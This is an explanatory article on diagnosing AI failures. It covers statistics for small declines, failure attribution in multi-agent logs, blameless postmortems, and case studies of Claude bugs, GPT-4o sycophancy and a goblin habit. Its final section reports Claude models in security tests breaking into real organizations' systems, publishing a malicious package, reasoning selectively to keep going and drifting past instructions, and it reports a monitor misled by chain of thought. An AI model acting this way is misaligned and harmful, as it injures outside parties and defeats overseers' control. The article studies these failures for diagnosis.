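Many complaints about AI products concern a small decline, not an outright failure. Suppose an assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. One failed task is hardly evidence of this, since the old version failed a fifth of the time. The usual estimate of the runs needed for each version is:

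n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real drop. The result is about 2,940 runs per version, or nearly 5,900 in total. Detecting a drop from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 runs per version, because success rates near 100% vary less by chance.

Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If 6.5% of the tasks change from success to failure and 3.5% change the other way, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the same three-point drop.

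Searching the history for a small decline therefore takes many runs. Bisecting 64 versions of a prompt requires six tests, and at 2,940 runs for each version tested and for the original, the total is more than 20,000. Each comparison would still miss a real drop one time in five. A team would probably do better to start with a few changes it already suspects.

A search for a single cause can also mislead when changes interact. The brevity instruction that Anthropic removed from Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, for example, caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. *Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (2018) describes a bisection tool that assumes each faulty file or function acts alone, because testing every subset would take far too long. Even a 20-line system prompt has 190 pairs of lines and more than a million subsets.

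### Changing one part of an AI system

Prompt ablation is the easiest of these experiments because it requires no retraining. But deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves the later lines up, and either change could affect the answers. Replacing the line with a harmless one of similar length is a useful check.

Engineers can also swap the model or the host and see whether the fault disappears. The test can mislead when two things changed at once. In an invented example, a company introduces a new model and a new prompt in the same week, and the assistant's success rate falls from 90% to 80%.

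| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 89% |
| New model | 89% | 80% |

Changing either the prompt or the model alone lowers the success rate from 90% to 89%. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would lower it to 88%, but it falls to 80%, so the other eight points come from the combination. Restoring either the old prompt or the old model brings the rate back to 89%, so engineers who tried restoring only one would blame that one. The company needs to test all four combinations to see what happened, and measuring an interaction takes about four times as many runs as measuring a simple difference of the same size.

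Investigators can also replay a logged request if the log contains the full input, the settings and the exact model version. Even then, the result may differ from the original. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) treats a replay as exact only if the weights and random seeds are fixed and the server processes one request at a time with no other work, which avoids differences caused by batching. On a commercial service, an investigator has to repeat the replay many times and estimate how often the failure occurs.

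A replay may be unnecessary if a log records what each stage passed to the next. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a fare of $5,000 and a model that then tells the user the fare is $1,000. The tool was right, so the error arose when the model used the tool's result.

Learned behavior takes the most computing power to trace, because testing a suspected cause means training the model again without it. That cause may be a set of training examples or a *reward signal*, a score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Developers can first narrow the search by bisecting *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights saved during training. If one checkpoint behaves well and the next doesn't, the cause is probably something in the training between them.

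The developer can then retrain from the last good checkpoint with one suspected ingredient removed. Testing four ingredients this way takes four runs, but it could miss a combined effect, like the one OpenAI suspected behind GPT-4o's flattery. Testing every combination takes 16 runs, and each may need repeating because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

### Which agent made the mistake?

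Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own role, such as searching the web or checking a result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that such agents can fail silently. An agent can make a bad decision early and show no sign of trouble until many steps later, whereas an ordinary program may stop with an error message at the faulty line.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for measuring how well language models can trace these failures. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system with logs of up to 130 steps.

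Three experts labeled the *decisive error* in each log, meaning the earliest step where correcting the agent's mistake, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into success. The experts spent 84 hours in total, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at finding the decisive step when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Bisection, in which GPT-4o repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error, was generally between the other two methods in accuracy. These figures give equal weight to the short and long logs, and include tests in which GPT-4o knew the correct answer to the task.

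Later methods do considerably better. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted spectrum-based localization by running each failed task another 20 times. They used a language model to group equivalent actions that were worded differently, then used a modified formula to rank the actions by how strongly they were associated with failure. The method took an average of 105 minutes per failure. It found the responsible agent 57.6% of the time and the decisive action 29.3% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the action using the plain Ochiai formula.

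Newer models have also improved on GPT-4o without any reruns. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several models directly which agent and step were at fault in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step most often in short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in long ones. The reported percentages imply a test set of only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a model's score on the long logs by more than three percentage points.

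Two other methods analyze the logs in more detail. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) first identifies which earlier messages each decision probably relied on, then checks whether the agent used them correctly. In one log, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the others repeated the mistake. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to recognize decisive errors from a language model's internal activity while the model processes the log.

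| Method | Decisive step found, short logs | Decisive step found, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, no answer given (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| 20 reruns (Ge and colleagues) | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Checking the use of earlier messages (Guo and colleagues) | 54.0% | 31.0% |
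| Trained network (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The studies used different test sets and procedures, so small gaps in this table mean little. The rerun method is the oldest of the improved methods but has the highest figure for long logs. Rerunning a task provides evidence that isn't in the original log, which may matter more when the log is too long to follow.

Some methods score much higher, but on easier tests. Jin and colleagues report 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of errors planted by researchers, after training on part of the same benchmark. In Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues' method found 31.0% of natural errors and 80.9% of planted ones. Part of the gap is due to run length, since accuracy on planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs of more than seven agent steps. Guo and colleagues also found that one log field revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs, and they deleted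 that field before testing.

Good results don't always carry over to other data either. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the faulty step 63.3% of the time on one collection of logs. When Jin and colleagues tested the same method on Who&When, it found the faulty step 26.3% of the time on the short logs and 21.8% on the long ones. An investigator should therefore use these tools to decide which steps to examine first, then check a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning the task.

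### Grading shared responsibility

Asking for one decisive step assumes that a failure has one cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. If two robots each receive a command that would cause a collision by itself, correcting only one command does not prevent the collision, so neither counts as a decisive error.

Du and Chen designed a system called Audita for such cases. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can secretly alter. After an incident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose change would have prevented the outcome, and grades each set:

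ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of messages to change, and W is the set of other messages that the calculation must hold fixed. An agent receives the highest grade of any set that includes one of its messages. An agent that is the sole cause gets 1. In the robot example, both commands have to change, so X has two members, W is empty, and each sender gets ½. The grades are not shares of blame, so they need not add up to 1. A missing message can also have a grade, for example when a supervisor fails to order a halt.

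Audita reports separately whether each agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether it contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. An agent can therefore be negligent without affecting the outcome, or contribute to an accident while following every rule.

Du and Chen tested this on a group of agents solving school mathematics problems, and planted some of the faults themselves. In 138 of the 145 bad outcomes, an agent that solved the problem wrongly shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers. Error was the sum of the gaps between the reported and true grades. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589, while Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. Removing the part that considers duties raised Audita's error to 0.408.

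That comparison favors Audita, because Du and Chen defined the true grades with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The judge could name only one culprit and was an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. A test on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault is more convincing. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the judge assigned blame in all of them, even though its instructions allowed the answer "none".

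The evidence all comes from simulations and test pipelines, not from products in use. Audita loses its advantage when it cannot rerun anything. On the Who&When logs, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judge, depending on how it read the log. Agents can also coordinate outside the record, which Audita can't detect. The computation doubles with each additional suspect message, so an exact calculation takes more than a second once there are about eight.

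Audita's verdicts also depend on the duties that someone registers in advance. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. An agent that follows a harmful rule breaches no duty, and whoever wrote the rule may not appear in the record.

Suppose the agent that combines the answers keeps choosing a wrong one because a line in its prompt makes it prefer the shortest. Deleting that line fixes the problem, and repeated runs can confirm this. Someone may have added the line deliberately to save money, added it for a test and forgotten to remove it, or written "shortest" when they meant "clearest". The runs would come out the same in all three cases, so to identify the right one, an investigator has to find out who added the line and why.

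## What developers' own postmortems show

The company that runs an AI system usually employs the people best placed to find out who added a line to a prompt and why. When they publish their findings, they often write a postmortem. Internet companies write postmortems after outages, and AI developers now also write them when a model starts behaving badly.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes how the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use postmortems. Each postmortem records how the incident affected users, what staff did about it, what caused it, and what changes are planned. Google decides in advance which incidents require one. These include any loss of data, downtime beyond a set threshold, and a failure of monitoring, which usually means a person found the problem before the automatic checks did. Senior engineers review each draft and ask, among other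 things, whether the search for causes went deep enough.

Google's postmortems are *blameless*, meaning that the writer identifies the actions that led to the incident but assumes that everyone involved "had good intentions". John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). Engineers who feel safe will describe what they did, what they expected to happen and what they wrongly assumed. Fear of punishment makes them leave out such details, so managers learn less about how people really do the work, and the weakness that caused the failure remains.

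### Where the search for causes stops

Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. The physician Richard Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Complex systems have many defenses, so a serious failure takes several small faults at once, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. John Allspaw applied this to websites in a 2012 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*. He suggested that people like a single root cause because it gives managers a quick answer and engineers one thing to fix.

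Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) argue in *The complexity of failure* that investigators construct causes by choosing which events to include. Their example is an airliner that tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A taxiway light had burned out, and an investigator could stop there. Another could ask why international rules on airport design didn't bind Taiwan, and would end up discussing the civil war in China and Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations.

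Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's list of reasons investigators stop looking for earlier causes. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, or one that somebody can correct, or they may have run out of information. They may also have found a politically acceptable cause, while the events behind it would embarrass the organization.

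How far a company traces an AI system's failure can determine which kind of cause it reports. If a model flatters users because a reward signal favored flattery, a company that stops at the reward signal can accurately report learned behavior. If it also examines the release, it may find that a manager knew about the problem and shipped the model anyway.

Still, some explanations are better than others, even when a failure has no single root cause. If removing a line from a prompt reliably ends a refusal, that line contributed to the refusal, even if other things did too. A long list of causes can also be a way to evade blame. Dekker and colleagues mention that BP's analysis of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found failures in several layers of defense, which critics saw as an attempt to spread the liability among other companies.

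Blameless postmortems are poorly suited to showing who made a decision. Allspaw considers "who?" irrelevant in almost every case, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent an engineer's mistake from happening again. But a user who wants to know whether the company chose to give worse answers is asking about a decision. A blameless postmortem can't be evidence of good intentions, because the format assumes them.

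Cook also gives a reason to look beyond the engineers. Organizations are often deliberately vague about how much risk they will accept in return for output or savings, and leave their staff to work it out under pressure. A postmortem can describe the resulting mistake in detail without mentioning the pressure. A company could fill this gap without naming or punishing anyone by stating the role of the person who approved a change, what they knew and which alternatives they rejected.

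### Three bugs in Claude

In late August 2025, many developers complained that Claude had gotten worse at writing code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code* (2025) reported that some suspected Anthropic of throttling the models or serving cheaper quantized versions. Others blamed the users, whose conversations or programs might have grown too long for the model to handle well.

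The suspicion of throttling had some basis. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, Anthropic was introducing weekly usage limits on August 28 because of heavy demand for Claude Code. The next day, it admitted in a status notice that an update to its serving software had degraded Claude Opus 4.1. In the same notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said it often makes changes to improve "efficiency and throughput" but always intends to keep the same quality. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but this fault was real and had lasted 56.5 hours.

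In mid-September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three separate bugs.

| Bug | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4; also Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 to September 4, or September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

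The routing error began when Anthropic was preparing some servers for conversations of up to a million tokens. Its software sent a few ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

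About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which helps explain why users disagreed so strongly online.

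The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, a type of AI chip. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault took longer to develop. The compiler is the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could disagree about which token ranked first. For example, 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to the same value in the 16-bit format. Anthropic added a workaround.

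In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in an approximate method for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

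This illustrates Cook's point. Users would not have been affected if the compiler had worked properly or if Anthropic had kept the workaround, so either failure could be called the root cause. The choice doesn't affect the classification here, because both were technical errors.

Anthropic also explained why it was slow to notice the decline. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing.

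Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The denial is credible for these three bugs. The routing error began three weeks before the new usage limits took effect, and its worst hour fell on a Sunday, when demand for a coding tool is presumably lower. Another bug inserted random Thai words into responses, which saves no computing power.

However, the corrupted output and the compiler fault both involved optimizations meant to speed up the software. Users who linked the decline to efficiency were therefore partly right, although Anthropic apparently didn't expect the optimizations to reduce quality. It later replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Three bugs are also far too little evidence for the word "never", and less than six months later Anthropic knowingly lowered the default reasoning effort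 in Claude Code.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers both a learned behavior in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and the decision to release that update. It reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

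An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

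If two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight toward what users like, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead, so training begins to favor it. OpenAI has not published the real weights and called its explanation an early assessment.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions alone. It chose to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

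Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared its fuller account to a good outage postmortem. That account is unusually frank about the launch decision, though it doesn't identify who made it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asked who had authorized the release and what OpenAI's internal messages showed about its knowledge of the risk. It also noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

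A New York Times investigation later supplied some of the missing information. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It confirms that OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts, but makes the warning sound more specific. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

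OpenAI had written that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant only formal test reports, or the people who approved the launch never learned of the Slack discussion. Dated messages from the channel could settle this.

According to four employees, users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to HH every day. OpenAI's postmortem mentions "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure but doesn't give this result, which matters for judging intent. The flattery was learned behavior. Nobody seems to have wanted it for its own sake, and OpenAI's Model Spec told the models to avoid it. But the company released a version that brought people back more often, knowing at least that some of its own experts disliked the model's manner, which probably helped bring them back.

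The system prompt, rather than the new weights, may have caused part of the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that "had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's postmortem mentions the system prompt only as something the company changed on the Sunday night to limit the damage. Running the new weights with the old system prompt, and the old weights with the new one, would show how much each contributed.

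OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about a day. The rollback removed every change in the update at once, so it confirmed that the update was responsible but didn't show which change was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

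### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less harmful habit in more detail. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

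OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, each group's share of mentions is divided by its share of responses:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Responses with the Nerdy setting therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. That is a strong clue about where to look for the cause, but it doesn't show whether training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI thought this partly explained the habit. People who chose the setting may also have talked more about fantasy games.

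OpenAI then examined the reward signals. It used its coding tool Codex to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the signal favoring the creatures in 16. If the signal had been equally likely to favor or disfavor them in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would have favored them in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation even if there were only 21 datasets, but the advantage within each dataset could still have been small.

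OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI explains that training can spread a rewarded habit to other settings. Some of the model's playful responses then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

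OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. The drop is only limited evidence that the reward caused the habit, since removing a setting that produced two-thirds of them would reduce the total even if the reward had no effect. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so the habit evidently no longer depended on the prompt.

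For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data. In the meantime, it instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, and published a command that removes this instruction so users can test whether the goblins return. Users can't repeat the audit of the reward signal, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without that signal, which would be the most direct test of the cause.

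The Nerdy personality was an intended policy, and the goblins were a learned side effect of training for it. OpenAI wrote that it had "unknowingly" rewarded mentions of the creatures. Nothing in the evidence contradicts this, and the mentions had no obvious benefit for the company.

### How far to believe a postmortem

A company's explanation is more credible when it describes a specific mechanism, because a detailed account is easier to disprove. Its dates should match reports that the company doesn't control. Other people should be able to repeat a test of the claimed cause, and the fix should work for the reason the company gives. An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight than a statement that helps it.

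The scores below are rough judgments, from 0 for a feature that is missing to 2 for one that is clearly present.

| Feature | Claude bugs | GPT-4o flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific mechanism | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dates that match outside reports | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Test that others can repeat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix that works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Admissions against interest | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 6 |

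The dates in Anthropic's postmortem fit the complaints in late August and the company's earlier status notices. The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the change that exposed the compiler fault, and *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, lists one bug as ending on September 5, while the postmortem gives September 4. These one-day differences look like careless editing. OpenAI's dates for GPT-4o also fit, since users complained almost immediately and employees later confirmed the sequence. For the goblins, most of the dated evidence comes from OpenAI's own measurements.

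Anthropic made the compiler fault repeatable by giving the compiler's engineers a short program that triggered it. The same program worked correctly on ordinary processors, which is strong evidence that the fault lay in how the compiler handled the TPUs. But Anthropic couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, and outsiders can't test the routing error at all. OpenAI published nothing that would let anyone test its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery.

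None of the fixes was clearly a complete success. Anthropic reported no further problems after its repairs, but only its own checks support this. GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback, and references to goblins returned in the next model.

OpenAI admitted the most fault in its account of GPT-4o, where it acknowledged overriding its own testers. Anthropic admitted that its tests were inadequate and that many users had received degraded answers, but its main finding, that bugs caused all the problems, also suited the company. OpenAI's admission about the goblin problem did it little harm.

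The accounts' totals are too close to rank them, and the accounts provide evidence about different things. Anthropic's test program is good evidence about which component failed but little evidence about anyone's motives. OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o is good evidence about a decision, but its explanation of the training remains tentative.

### The temptation to say "bug"

A company that has made an unpopular decision may prefer to call the result a bug, because a mistake seems more forgivable than a choice and the company can promise a fix without changing its priorities. But calling it a bug may reduce blame less than companies expect. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that had skipped adequate tests about as much as one that had ignored its test results.

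A company that falsely blames a bug also risks exposure. If exposure would cost ten times what the lie saves, the company comes out ahead by lying, on average, only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. That chance depends largely on how many people know the truth. If 40 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. With five employees, the chance is about 5%. Falsely blaming a bug is therefore more tempting when a few executives made the decision than when several teams discussed it on Slack.

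Technical detail makes lying harder. To invent the compiler fault, Anthropic would have needed a program that really failed on the chips and the cooperation of the compiler's engineers. A company can deny a motive without either. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power had led it to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

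Leaving something out is safer for a company than lying, and probably more common. Every sentence in OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortem could be true, but it leaves out how often users came back to the new version. Readers should therefore notice where an explanation stops and ask what the people involved knew just before that point.

Companies also choose which incidents to write about. Anthropic noted that it doesn't usually publish so much detail about its infrastructure. If companies are more willing to explain bugs than unpopular decisions, published postmortems will make bugs look more common than they are. An investigator shouldn't use them to set the prior probability of a bug.

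An honest account can also be wrong. Dekker and colleagues recommend that investigators keep every conclusion open to revision once its flaws become clear. OpenAI allowed for revision by calling its explanation of GPT-4o an early assessment, and Anthropic revised its diagnosis of a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026.

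## Replaying an incident with the evidence changed

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests for similar cases. It found three in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a machine on a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

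Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and took data about the company's users. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organization's system after its assigned target shut down.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the main cause was a bug in the test setup. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic's evidence for this was the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic criticized how far Mythos 5 had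 gone, but was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped after recognizing a real company.

By August 31, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the test setup (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 9, identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. It had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for its next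 Mythos model, citing the recent incidents.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses a language model to flag dangerous actions in transcripts, made the same mistake. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%.

### Editing the record and running it again

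Much of the revised diagnosis relies on *resampling*, or re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded episode, often after editing the information before that point. An investigator who suspects that some information affected the model's behavior can test this in four steps.

1. Choose a point in the record shortly before the action in question.
2. Make several copies of everything the model had seen by then. Leave one copy alone and change the information of interest in the others.
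3. Run the model many times from each copy. Another model invents the results of its actions, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. Compare how often the model takes the action with each copy.

The unedited copy is essential because models act partly at random. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 for five turns from the point where it had been about to commit to publishing the package. With the record unedited, it acted outside the exercise's boundary in only about 45% of runs, so a single re-run in which it stayed inside the boundary would prove very little.

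If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought everything was simulated, stronger evidence that its target was real should have made it stop. Anthropic added details typical of real systems to the results the model had just received. The share of runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the boundary stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation made no significant difference either. Mythos 5 gave up its original route only when the results included a plain statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

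The model's beliefs therefore affected its behavior, since it stopped when it was certain the target was real. But it carried on when it acknowledged that the target might be real, which can fairly be called reckless.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information. It had already called the target a real website in its chain of thought, so Anthropic tested whether the model thought it had permission. The table shows how often the model engaged with the target company's system after each change to the evidence.

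| Information added | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.8% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice from the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so there were probably 48 runs in each condition. If the runs were independent, a fall from 33 to 11 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Opus 4.7 apparently attacked because it assumed it had authorization. Only 1.5% of re-runs included reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorized the attack.

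So the two models had different faults, though both had attacked real systems. A clear statement of what was off limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 also obeyed such statements, but only briefly. When the last thing it read was a message telling it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of runs. When one turn of its own activity followed the message, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns, in 40%. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. A developer who tested the message only as the last thing the model read would have greatly overestimated its effect in an episode of nearly 1,900 actions.

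Resampling also gave Anthropic less reason to be reassured by the research model. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each set of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending with the model stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

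In another experiment on the research model, Anthropic wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model backed off every time the opening said the situation was real and carried on every time it said the situation was simulated. But a neutral opening also seemed to raise the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%. Since an edit can itself change the model's behavior, an investigator needs a neutral edit for comparison, as in a prompt ablation.

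The record before the chosen point is harder to deal with. A model that resumes mid-attack may continue partly because the record shows it attacking, so resampling from that point can't show what it would have done from a fresh start.

### Questions, fresh copies and activations

Anthropic also interrupted the recorded episodes to ask the models about their situation. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen to near zero, although the model had seen many more signs that the internet was real.

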